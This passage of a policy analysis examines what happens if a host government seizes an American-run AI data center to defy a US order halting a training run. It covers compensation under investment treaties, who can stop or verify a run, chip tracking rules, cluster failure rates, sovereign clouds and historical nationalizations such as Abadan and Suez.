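|---|---|
| Host keeps the site and pays the full award | $3.8 billion plus $950 million in interest |
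| Host returns everything after five years and pays nothing | A site worth $1.47 billion |
| Host returns everything after six months and pays rent at the Palermo court's rate | A site worth $3.34 billion, plus $95 million |

In the second outcome, only $470 million of the value is in the equipment. The date of valuation matters for the same reason. If a state took property unlawfully and it has since risen in value, tribunals sometimes value it as of the date of the award. This helped the owners of an airport terminal in Hungary, but an owner of AI chips would want them valued as of the day of the seizure.

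The third outcome should worry owners most. In six months the equipment loses about $460 million in value, yet under the Palermo formula the owner recovers only about a fifth of that. If the equipment lost 15% of its value a year instead of 30%, the owner would recover about two-fifths of the loss. A tribunal could choose a fairer measure, such as the market rent for similar chips. But if it decided that the host had neither taken the site nor treated the owner unfairly, it would award nothing. And if the halt order had kept the whole cluster idle for those six months, the host could deny causing the loss.

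If the owner has an even chance of winning and a 70% chance of collecting, the $4.75 billion award in the first outcome has an expected value of about $1.7 billion before legal fees.

The example leaves out the unfinished AI model, which could be the most valuable thing on the site. Tribunals are reluctant to award profits from a business that has not started. In *Bear Creek*, the company claimed more than $500 million for its undeveloped mine and received about $18 million, based on what it had already spent. An AI developer might recover its spending on electricity and staff but not the billions it expected to earn. If it had saved a recent checkpoint elsewhere, its compensation for the interrupted run would be even smaller.

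The timetable favors the host even more than the amounts do. Under the US model BIT, an investor must wait six months after the events before filing a claim. A host that could operate the cluster could finish a ten-week training run, copy the resulting model and return the building before the company was allowed to file.

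## Who can stop a training run

Arbitration takes years, but a training run can end in seconds. A run continues only while every party that supplies something essential keeps supplying it. If it needs a job command, access rights, electricity, cooling and working chips, any party that supplies one of these can stop the run by withholding it.

The more parties a training run depends on, the more likely it is to be interrupted. If five parties each had a 95% chance of cooperating until the run was finished, and each decided independently, the chance that all five would cooperate would be about 77%. In a dispute over a halt order, their decisions would not be independent, because one letter from the US government could make both the AI developer and the operator withdraw.

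Something is indispensable to a training run only if nobody can replace it in time. At a site with backup generators, the run needs either the grid or the generators, so if the power company disconnects the site, the generators may simply start. A host government, however, can send police to switch off both.

### What each party can withhold

The AI developer controls the training job. Its engineers can save a checkpoint and end the run, then resume it later. The operator can also end the job, even if the developer objects, by removing the developer's access to the machines. The developer and operator may be the same company, as is probably the case with OpenAI at Stargate UAE.

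Withdrawing an encryption key can take longer to stop a run. Machines in the middle of a job have usually unlocked what they need, so they may keep running until they restart or have to open more stored data. If the holder destroys every copy of a key, nobody, including the developer, can recover the checkpoints encrypted with it.

The host government can cut off electricity, cooling and the outside network, and can keep staff from entering the site. Its authority to do so under emergency statutes varies by country. Without cooling, AI chips overheat within minutes, then slow down or switch themselves off. If the cluster stops suddenly, the training run loses any progress made since the last checkpoint.

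The power company can withhold only the grid connection. It might do so on the host government's instructions or because of an unpaid bill. In the UAE, where state-backed companies plan the power supply, the power company would probably make the same decision as the government.

The US government has to act through the developer or the operator, so how fast it can stop a training run depends on how quickly the company obeys. Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order suggests that this might take only hours. Washington could reach a large share of foreign AI computing this way. Richardson and colleagues found that, by investment value, US companies operated 56% of foreign projects with reported AI uses, and another 25% had no identifiable operator.

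The times in the table are rough estimates, because they depend on the design of the site.

| What someone withholds | Who can withhold it | How soon the run stops | Whether it can resume | How others could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job | Developer or operator, including on US orders | Seconds to minutes | Yes, from the last checkpoint | Job records and chip activity |
| Access rights | Operator, including on US orders | Minutes, if the operator also ends current jobs | Yes, once the operator restores access | Operator's records |
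| Keys | Whoever holds them | Possibly not until the next restart | Yes, unless the holder destroys every copy | Difficult without the holder's help |
| Outside network | Host government or local carriers | Minutes, or not at all if the site can run alone | Usually | Both ends can see the lost link, but outsiders can't see what the machines do next |
| Electricity | Host government, or power company for the grid alone | At once, or when backup power runs out | Yes, minus the work since the last checkpoint | Power company's meters |
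| Cooling | Host government or whoever runs the building | Minutes | Yes, unless heat damages the equipment | Instruments at the site |
| Site staff | Operator, contractors or host government | Days to weeks, as failed parts accumulate | Yes | Observers at the site |

The powers differ most in how precisely they work. The developer can stop one run and leave every other job on the cluster running. A power company can't cut off a single job, so if it disconnects a site without backup power, a hospital records system hosted there shuts down along with the training run.

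### Before and after a seizure

A host government can already stop a training run by cutting the electricity, so seizing the data center adds little to that power. A seizure does let officials be more selective. They can switch off one hall and keep another running, or have the machines save a checkpoint before shutting down if the staff know how and will cooperate. They can also check for themselves whether the machines are busy.

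The US government loses more in a seizure. Beforehand, the company's employees at the site can carry out a halt order by hand if the remote system fails, and report what they see. The company also has complete job records. Nvidia (2026), in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, says it checks customers' sites after delivery to make sure its products are still where they are permitted to be. Once the host government controls the entrance, these visits need its permission.

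The company may still be able to stop or lock the machines remotely until the host cuts the connection. Cutting the connection might itself stop the run, as might happen if India used its network powers. Any lock the company applied beforehand stays in place.

Cutting the connection also removes the US government's last direct view of the machines. The run might continue for a while if the cluster can work without the outside link, and otherwise it would stop. The company in California could not tell which had happened.

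If the company ends the job before the host state acts, the host has to restart the training run. If the host cuts the company's connection first, the run may still be going, and the host only has to avoid interrupting it. That is easier than restarting at first, but it gets harder every time a part fails.

### A run on one site and a run on two

Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips at a single site abroad has six weeks left. The developer, the operator and the host government can each stop it, and so can the power company if the site lacks enough backup power. Washington can act through the developer and the operator. If the company disobeys a halt order, Washington could also ask the host government to disconnect the site, but this would work only if the host shared Washington's fears.

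Suppose the company adds 50,000 chips in a second country and uses both sites for the same run. If the software needs both sites at every step, the second country's government, the power company there, and whoever controls the cables between the sites can each stop the whole run, even though most of the chips are in the first country.

The software might instead be able to continue on whichever site remains. If speed depends only on the number of chips, the last six weeks of work would take nine weeks without the second site and 18 without the first. Neither host could then stop the run alone, although either could delay it. An intermediate case is also likely, in which the run stops when one site fails and engineers restart it on the other.

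The halt order is harder to enforce on this flexible kind of run. The company can end the job at both sites, but each site may hold a recent checkpoint, and the two host governments may respond differently. One government could let inspectors in while the other seized its site and tried to continue the run from the checkpoint. Washington would need to confirm the halt in both countries.

A halt order would also have to define which machines belong to the run. One possible model is an American export rule, issued in November 2026, that limits the computing power of AI chips used by foreign companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centers together, including "digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data." Similar wording in a halt order would make it harder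 to argue that the second site was a separate project.

If one of the two sites were in the United States and the run could not continue without it, Washington could stop the run and inspect part of it without any foreign government's help. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) recommends keeping the most advanced AI training in the United States and its closest allies, mainly to preserve the American lead. That policy would also reduce the number of runs that Washington could not inspect. But it conflicts with the plans of host governments that are paying for large clusters and want to use them for more than serving finished models.

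### What chip-level measures could add

Nvidia, the chip maker, is not in the table. It can refuse to sell a customer more chips or spare parts, but it says it can't remotely switch off chips it has already delivered. If the chips needed regular permission from Nvidia or Washington to keep working, that permission would be another essential supply, and a host government could not get it by seizing the building.

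#### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected proposals to build a way to disable chips into the chips themselves. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," because anyone who gained control of it could disable the chips. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let others tamper with the system.

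The company has a commercial reason to take this position, since foreign customers would be less willing to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Its security argument is still serious, particularly for its examples of chips in medical scanners and air traffic systems. A control that applied only to the largest AI clusters would avoid most of those cases, but a thief or a software fault could still stop every such cluster at once.

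At least one US lawmaker has proposed something closer to remote disablement. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a 2025 proposal to require location checks on AI chips and "boot restrictions" that would limit when they could start up. Such restrictions might prevent a seized cluster from restarting, but wouldn't necessarily interrupt a run already in progress.

#### Location and activity reports

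Nvidia has instead developed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program on its machines that sends readings to an online service, including each chip's power use, temperature and activity. The program is read-only, so it can't change how the machines work, according to Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia might therefore see chips in a forbidden country and have no technical way to deactivate them.

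The service can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The chip signs measurements with a built-in certificate, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. This works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips. The GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE are Blackwell systems.

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it was optional. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips worldwide, about as many as Reuters expected in the first phase of Stargate UAE alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed how it would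 enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

The requirement seems to leave out American companies that run their own data centers abroad, which are the main case here. The U.S. government also does not receive all the location data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that Nvidia does not automatically receive this data from every customer that uses the software. After a seizure, the host's manager would take over the customer's role and could decide whether to share any data.

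Another way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 600 kilometers in two milliseconds. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 kilometers away, because the signal travels there and back. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

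Location checks are useful against smuggling but reveal little about a seizure, because the chips in a seized cluster don't move. Officials in Washington would correctly see that the chips were still near Abu Dhabi. The checks would help if the host sold the chips or shipped them to another country.

#### The Chip Security Act and the new export rule

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, began as a response to smuggling. A draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required exported AI chips to have a security mechanism "that permits location verification."

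The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. This version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It required the Commerce Department to write rules within a year for reporting unapproved movements of chips or changes in who uses them. A supporter quoted in the committee's announcement still described the bill as location verification.

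The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the act in its annual defense bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

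These accounts of the act describe no power for Washington to stop a training run remotely. If the final law keeps the reporting rule in the March version, that rule could be more relevant to a seizure than location tracking, because a seizure changes who uses the chips even if none of them move. The report would give Washington evidence for penalties, but it would not affect the machines.

The November export rule also requires a license when a data center anywhere provides more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data center if it starts serving such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A host state that seized a cluster and rented it to a Chinese developer could therefore put local companies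 in violation of US law.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It makes an exception for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Malaysia seized an American cluster and gave it to a Malaysian company, the exception would presumably no longer cover the chips. People and companies that broke the rule could face penalties, but the chips would keep working.

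The rule does not let the US government order American developers to halt a training run, but it shows that the government now claims authority over the use of chips in foreign data centers as well as over their sale. That claim may still need a firmer legal basis, since Nvidia said it backed efforts in Congress to explicitly authorize the remote access rules.

### Confirming that a run has stopped

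If an engineer in California can stop the run, it largely does not matter who holds the building, as far as the original run on the day of the seizure is concerned. A company that has ended the job, locked the machines and kept the only keys has stopped that run, whatever the police at the site do next.

A halt order is much less useful if nobody can tell whether the machines stay stopped. The company can prove to Washington that it sent the command, and perhaps that the cluster carried it out. Those records can't show whether the run restarted after the connection closed. The host government may say that the run is still stopped, but Washington would have good reason to doubt a government that had just seized the site to defy a halt order.

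After a seizure, how confident Washington can be that a training run has stopped depends mostly on what the host has. If the host has no readable checkpoint and no copy of the training code, Washington can be fairly confident that the original run has stopped without seeing the machines. If the company left usable copies at the site, Washington would need inspectors. The host might also start a new run, which would be a serious gap if Washington ordered the halt because it feared a type of model that others could also train.

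Electricity use is probably the best outside evidence of whether a training run has stopped. A large cluster draws far more power when it is training than when it is idle, and the power company can measure the difference, but it can't tell from the meter what the chips are computing. A site that still serves hospitals or runs finished models for customers may draw a lot of power while fully complying with the order. Verifying that a whole site is off is therefore much easier than verifying that one run has stopped.

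Readings from the chips could help verify a partial halt. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can already alert customers when chips fall below a chosen level of activity, a feature designed to find wasted capacity. If most of a cluster's chips had been idle for weeks, a large training run could not have been using them. But busy chips would prove little without job records, and missing readings could mean either that the machines were off or that someone had disconnected them.

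The operator would normally be the best source of those records. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could enforce regulations and verify AI companies' commitments about computing use. A seizure removes the operator from that role. The host's manager could keep similar records, but Washington would have little reason to trust them.

The host may also want proof that the company has not continued the run elsewhere. If the company saved a checkpoint in the United States, it could stop the run in Abu Dhabi and continue it in Texas. A host that had paid for part of the work might suspect that the halt order was a way to move the model home, and could refuse to admit American inspectors unless its own were allowed into the company's American data centers. The simplest way for the host to prove that the run had stopped on its soil would be to disconnect the whole site and let outsiders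 read the meters, but then it could not use the chips for anything else.

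## Whether a host government could keep a seized cluster running

A host government that seized an AI cluster could probably use some of the chips within weeks. But it could finish the original training run only if the American company had left nearly everything the run needed on site and in usable form.

Resuming the same training run is the hardest task for the host government. Using a finished model already on the cluster to answer users' requests is easier. Starting different work with openly available models is easiest, because the host needs the least from the American company. The table shows what each task requires and who could withhold it.

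| What the host needs | To resume the run | To serve a model on the site | To start new work | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | A complete, readable checkpoint | Readable weights | Published weights | AI developer, except for published weights |
| Code and data | The developer's training code and data | Serving software | Its own or public code and data | AI developer, for anything private |
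| Keys | For the checkpoint, the data and the machines | For the weights and the machines | For the machines | Developer, operator or customer |
| Management software | For most of the cluster at once | For a small group of machines | For as many machines as the job uses | Operator |
| Engineers | People who know this run | People who can serve large models | People who can run a cluster | Their employers and the engineers themselves |
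| Spare parts | Many, and quickly | Few at first | Few at first | Chip makers, other suppliers and the US government |
| Vendor support | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Vendors and the US government |

### Resuming the interrupted run

A host that had only the model's weights could train the model further, but it could not resume the same run. Training software also keeps a record for each of the model's parameters, called the optimizer state, and uses it to calculate the next adjustment. A full checkpoint contains both the weights and the optimizer state, according to *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on restarting failed training jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that the state for a common optimizer takes up six times as much memory as the weights.

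The host would also need the training code, the data and someone who knew what the developer planned to do next. Engineers change a large run while it is under way. Over three months at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, they deliberately stopped and restarted jobs 9,582 times to alter code or data, accounting for 17% of the incidents Wan and colleagues recorded. Over ten days, one job on 1,000 chips ran in 28 separate stretches because of both faults and engineers' adjustments. Long runs also pass through stages that use different data and settings. A government with a perfect checkpoint might still have to guess what the developer had planned for the next stage, and could end up with a worse model than the developer would have made.

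Meta's experience is more encouraging for a host. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's account of training its largest model at the time, reports that 54 days of the run required significant manual intervention only three times. Automation handled the other problems, and engineers never had to intervene to correct the training itself. A nearly finished run with equally good automation might need little attention. But Meta's own engineers had built that automation and were available when it failed.

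The developer can withhold most of what the host would need by doing nothing. If it already holds the only keys to the checkpoint, it does not have to damage the site or go to court. The host also could not easily replace the developer's engineers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states have no research workforce able to train a leading model and could not hire one, and that money alone does not buy the leading developers' know-how. The UAE is better placed than most, since Emirati engineers have already produced the Falcon family of models, but they would still be taking over someone else's code in the middle of a training run.

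A host that got a readable checkpoint could not easily continue training from it at a safer site. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because thousands of chips have to stay closely synchronized. The host would need another cluster of similar size or have to accept a much slower run.

### Serving a model already on the site

Serving a model takes far fewer machines than training one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is among the largest whose size is public. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Each Nvidia B200 chip in the cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has 192 gigabytes, so 15 of them could hold the weights. A working copy might use 24 or 32 chips, to leave room for users' requests. The host could start with one copy on a tiny part of a 100,000-chip cluster and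 add more as it learned to run them.

The copies also work independently, so a broken machine interrupts only one of them. Serving still requires people who understand the software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes failures in which staff had to stop a serving program that kept crashing, or take a bad machine out of service when the automation had not done so in time.

The host government could not run a model on the cluster without weights it can read. A site used only for training might hold no finished model. A site that served customers would hold the weights, but the developer or a customer might hold the decryption keys, and the host could be unable to reload the model after a restart.

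The developer's legal rights would give it little protection, as Carlsberg found with its brands in Russia. A model with readable weights would get no improvements or safety fixes from the developer after the seizure, but it could remain useful for years in offices, hospitals or the armed forces.

### Starting different work with open models

A host can do without the developer by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It could serve the model as is, adapt it to the national language or train a smaller one of its own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, adapting an open model costs a few million dollars, and a government can build its own capacity to serve models for tens to low hundreds of millions. At those prices, seizing a multibillion-dollar cluster for this purpose looks like a poor choice unless the government cannot buy chips.

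Open models are weaker than the best private ones, at least for some work. In a British and American government test cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that governments may restrict access to open models, and advise states to keep lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them. A host that had done this before a crisis could load the model without anyone's permission.

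The host government would still need the machines to accept its commands, and an operator that held the control plane and the administrators' keys could lock it out. This is the main way an American company could prevent new work on a seized cluster. A local company that already owned the chips, as G42 probably does at Stargate UAE, might have its own administrator rights, or at least a better claim to the vendor's help.

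Engineers who can run a cluster are easier to replace than people who know a particular training run. Cloud companies, universities and supercomputing centers in many countries employ such engineers, and a friendly government could send more. The replacements could start with a few hundred chips and expand gradually, whereas a team trying to resume the original run would need most of the cluster working at once.

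### How often a large cluster fails

In most large training runs, the chips exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop the whole run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have about one every half hour.

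Later figures suggest a wide range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), by Meta engineers, reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a newer run on about 32,000 chips. Lablup, which makes cluster management software, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 chips in South Korea. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a newly opened cluster of more than 1,600 chips of a new type. The table scales all three figures the same way, assuming eight chips per server for Meta's newer run.

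| Cluster | Chips | Failures a day | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 7.8 | 47 |
| Meta, newer run | About 32,000 | 9 | 29 |
| South Korean cluster | 504 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Microsoft, new type of chip | More than 1,600 | 5.5 | Up to 345 |

These rows are only roughly comparable because, for example, Microsoft counted disruptions anywhere in the cluster, while Meta counted interruptions to one job. Still, the high Microsoft figure should concern a government thinking of seizing a newly opened site, because new equipment has faults that nobody has documented yet.

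Proportional scaling may also be too optimistic. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 chips, a failure would occur every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. That is almost three times the rate predicted by scaling up proportionally from their own 32,000-chip run.

#### What slow restarts would cost

How quickly a cluster recovers matters as much as how often it fails. With a conventional design, Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart a job on about 100,000 chips. If such a job fails every 18 minutes, it spends only 44% of the time training. Meta then developed a method that lets most of the cluster keep running while one part recovers, which raised the share to 80%. A training run with six weeks left at the 80% rate would take about 11 weeks at 44%.

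A less experienced team would do worse. If it needed an hour for each restart and the machines failed after every 18 minutes of work, the run would advance less than a quarter of the time, even ignoring the work lost since the last checkpoint. With the same slow restarts, a job on 16,384 chips that failed as often as Llama 3 did would advance about three-quarters of the time. A host with inexperienced staff would therefore get much more work done with six separate jobs of that size than with one run across the whole cluster. Splitting the cluster this way suits new work well, but the original run may have been designed to use all of it.

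### Software faults and broken parts

Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips caused 148 interruptions, chip memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Hardware also accounted for 78% of interruptions in the newer Meta run.

A hardware fault doesn't always require a new part. Kim and colleagues cite two studies in which engineers sometimes only had to restart the job on the same machines. This worked for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% on a 256-chip cluster. The remaining failures called for a reset, a repair or a replacement. Ten of the 17 failures at Lablup's cluster produced an Nvidia error code, and the standard response to each was to restart or reset something. Some machines kept failing anyway, and three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times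 operators kept a machine out of a job.

Telling infrastructure faults from bugs in the developers' code takes skill. Wan and colleagues traced 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it was not allowed to use, and found that infrastructure caused 21 and the developers' code caused 41. A technician who saw only the symptom might replace a working chip and leave the bug in place.

#### How long the parts would last

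At 47 interruptions a day, a 100,000-chip run would have about 2,000 interruptions in six weeks, roughly 1,550 of them involving hardware. If the host could not repair anything and each hardware interruption permanently disabled a different eight-chip server, the cluster would lose about 12% of its chips. At 80 interruptions a day, it would lose 21%. Both figures are deliberately pessimistic, since many of those servers would work again after a reset.

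Other research suggests similar losses. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of chip errors on Delta, an American supercomputer, and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to absorb failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM's rates applied to whole machines and nobody fixed any, a cluster would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in a year.

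A shortage of chips would therefore be unlikely to stop the host from running the cluster in the first few months. The host could use the healthy machines and take parts from the broken ones, much as the Cubans improvised at their refineries. A shortage of parts that many machines share, such as cooling pumps, large network switches and storage systems, could be more serious. Newer designs like Nvidia's GB300 also connect 72 chips in one rack, so a fault in the rack's shared equipment could disable far more than eight chips.

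#### Diagnosis and outside help

Finding the broken part could be harder than replacing it. A single machine can have over 100 replaceable units, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes the AI system Google uses to diagnose its machines. Technicians carry out the repair the system recommends and retest the machine. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over.

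The Google system cut downtime on one family of chips by 18.3% compared with the hand-written rules it replaced. If a host government lost such a system but kept the older rules, downtime would rise by about 22%, which is tolerable. If the operator ran both elsewhere, the government would lose both, and local technicians would have to work from manuals and experience.

*SIGMA* reports that Microsoft cut the time needed to return a faulty machine to service from 116 hours to 12 by automating repairs and connecting the repair process to Azure's internal systems. A host government cut off from those systems might have to wait days for each machine. Some repairs are slow even for large operators with full access to their suppliers. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a large operator that finished nine out of ten repairs to its own design of network card within 188 hours, but needed 289 hours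 to finish the same share for a supplier's card.

Some problems take several companies to diagnose. At the South Korean cluster, five organizations, including Nvidia's local branch and the supplier of the storage system, shared their monitoring data. They found a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but had not shown up in tests with two to four. Lablup argues that no single team could have identified it. The US government could tell American suppliers not to help a seized site, just as it once cut Dresser France off from its parent company's design data. The suppliers' local branches might then face the same conflict between two governments as the operator.

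### Clouds designed to run without their vendor

American cloud companies sell systems that can operate without a connection to the United States. An air-gapped cloud has no link to outside networks. A sovereign cloud gives local people or companies more control over the data and operations, though it may stay connected. A host that had bought either kind would be in a much better position to keep it running than one that seized an ordinary data center.

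Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Staff who live in the EU run it through German subsidiaries, and it is separate from Amazon's other cloud regions. Amazon says the cloud could keep running indefinitely if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that approved local staff could use a copy of the source code to maintain it. Amazon still owns the cloud, but if Germany appointed a temporary administrator to those subsidiaries, that administrator would gain the control plane and people who know how to operate it, which most local subsidiaries would not provide.

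Google's air-gapped product leaves even more under local control. The hardware and control plane are on the customer's premises, and the customer or a local partner can handle daily operations. Google designed the product to run without ever connecting to the company. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defense company Thales, runs a separate cloud built on Google's technology and checks Google's updates before installing them. If the updates stopped, S3NS could keep using the last version it had accepted.

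Microsoft's Azure Local shows why contract details matter. The ordinary version runs on the customer's machines but must contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing work continues, but the customer cannot create new virtual machines (the software-defined computers on which cloud customers run their programs). Microsoft also offers a disconnected version with its own local control plane. A government could easily mistake the ordinary version for the disconnected one and find out only when it lost the ability to create virtual machines a month into a crisis.

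In April 2025 Microsoft president Brad Smith made a broader promise to European governments. The company would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use the code if Microsoft ever had to suspend its services in Europe. He also promised to fight in court any order to suspend them. The Swiss copy would be valuable, but the partners would still have to turn it into a running service with their own engineers and access to data centers, which could take months if they had not practiced. The promise also does not cover the models or keys of an AI developer that rents Microsoft's machines.

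Any of these clouds could probably run disconnected for months without updates and with little trouble, since software does not stop working because it is old. Digital certificates and licenses with fixed expiry dates could stop parts of a site sooner. Known security flaws would also accumulate, though an air-gapped site is less exposed to attack. The companies' claims are mostly about a lost connection with an owner who wants the service to continue, so they are weaker evidence about an owner who is trying to withdraw it.

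None of these arrangements would be enough to resume a large training run. The companies designed them mainly for government records, business software and smaller AI jobs, and a developer training its most valuable model has little reason to leave its keys and code with a local partner. The arrangements do show that the operator and its customer choose whether a site is controlled remotely, and that a host with enough bargaining power could insist on something else before the site opens. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Building a national data center often moves a country's dependence to another part of the system without ending it.

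### Abadan and Suez

Governments have seized complex foreign-run facilities before and lost most of the foreign staff. Iran's oil industry nearly stopped after the government seized it in 1951, but the Suez Canal kept operating after Egypt seized it in 1956.

In 1951 Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which the British government partly owned. The last British employees left the company's refinery at Abadan, the largest in the world, in early October. Britain organized a boycott, and the company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Other large oil companies, which controlled most of the world's tankers, joined the boycott. In 1952 British authorities in Aden detained the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil. Iran's oil production fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to roughly 20,000 in 1952.

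The boycott probably explains more of that collapse than the loss of staff does. Iranian engineers and workers kept part of the refinery running to supply their own country. They might have struggled to run all of it, but they had little reason to try when hardly anyone would carry or buy the products. Oil from other countries replaced Iran's. After a coup backed by Britain and the United States in 1953, a group of foreign companies took over running the industry.

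In July 1956, Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. The company had about 200 pilots to guide ships through the canal, and only around 40 were Egyptian. Most of the foreign pilots walked out in mid-September, and British and French officials expected traffic to back up. Egypt made the remaining pilots work longer hours, recruited others from several countries, and kept ships moving at close to the normal rate. The canal closed only in November, after Israel, Britain and France attacked and Egypt sank ships to block it.

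Egypt had two advantages over Iran. Experienced sailors in many countries could learn the pilots' work fairly quickly, and customers had to come to Egypt because the canal was the shortest route, whereas Iran had to sell its oil abroad in a market that its opponents could largely close.

Running a seized cluster for new work would be like running the canal, as long as the machines accepted the host's commands. The host could recruit engineers from several countries, load a model it already had and use the results itself, so it would not depend on foreign buyers. Over several years the host's position would become more like Iran's, because Washington could discourage suppliers from selling it new chips and parts.

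A host government could keep serving a model already on the site if the weights were readable and the users were local, much as Egypt kept the Suez Canal running after nationalizing it in 1956. Selling the service abroad would be harder, as Iran found when it tried to export oil from Abadan after nationalizing its oil industry in 1951. Foreign companies might fear American penalties, and most of them could buy a similar service elsewhere.

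Resuming the interrupted run would be closer to operating the Abadan refinery, but in one respect the host would be worse off than Iran was. The Iranians had the whole refinery and understood enough of it to make fuel for their own country. Without a readable checkpoint, the host could not continue any part of the original run, however many engineers it hired. If the company had left a checkpoint, the code and the keys on site, the host would mainly lack people who knew the run, and finding them in time would be harder than replacing the Suez Canal pilots was.

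## What each side could do to the other

Even if a host government found enough engineers to run a seized cluster, it would have to weigh the value of the machines against how the United States could retaliate. The United States could also lose from a confrontation, because host governments control power, land and money that American AI companies want. The balance of leverage between the two sides changes over the life of a data center.

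### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments often demand more from foreign investors they once offered generous terms. Before a company opens a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government offers good terms to attract it. Once the mine is open and profitable, the company can't leave without losing what it spent. Officials learn the business, the old terms start to look too generous, and the government demands more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A standard example is Chile's largest copper mines, which American companies had run for decades when Chile bought 51% stakes in them in the late 1960s. Chile nationalized the mines in 1971.

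The political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested the idea on manufacturing in developing countries in 1987 and found no similar steady shift of bargaining power toward the host. Where technology kept changing, the host gained power slowly, if at all, because it still needed whatever the parent company would bring next.

A data center's land, building and power lines stay where they are, but its chips age. In the compensation example, a $5 billion site had $4 billion of computing equipment that lost 30% of its value a year. After four years that equipment would be worth about $960 million, slightly less than the land, building, power and cooling. By then the company would have to install new chips or let the site fall behind newer data centers.

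The host's leverage over such a site would be greatest just after each delivery of new chips, when the company had the most to lose and the host could use the best machines. It would then shrink as the chips aged and the host began to need the next shipment. If the equipment lost only 15% of its value a year, it would still be worth about $2.1 billion after four years, and the host could wait longer before it needed more.

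Old chips still work, however, and a host that only wanted to run hospital software or a modest national model might not care about the next generation. Vernon's bargain also depends on both sides expecting to keep dealing with each other. A government that believed one unfinished model would decide its future security might give up all later chip shipments to get that model.

### What Washington could withhold

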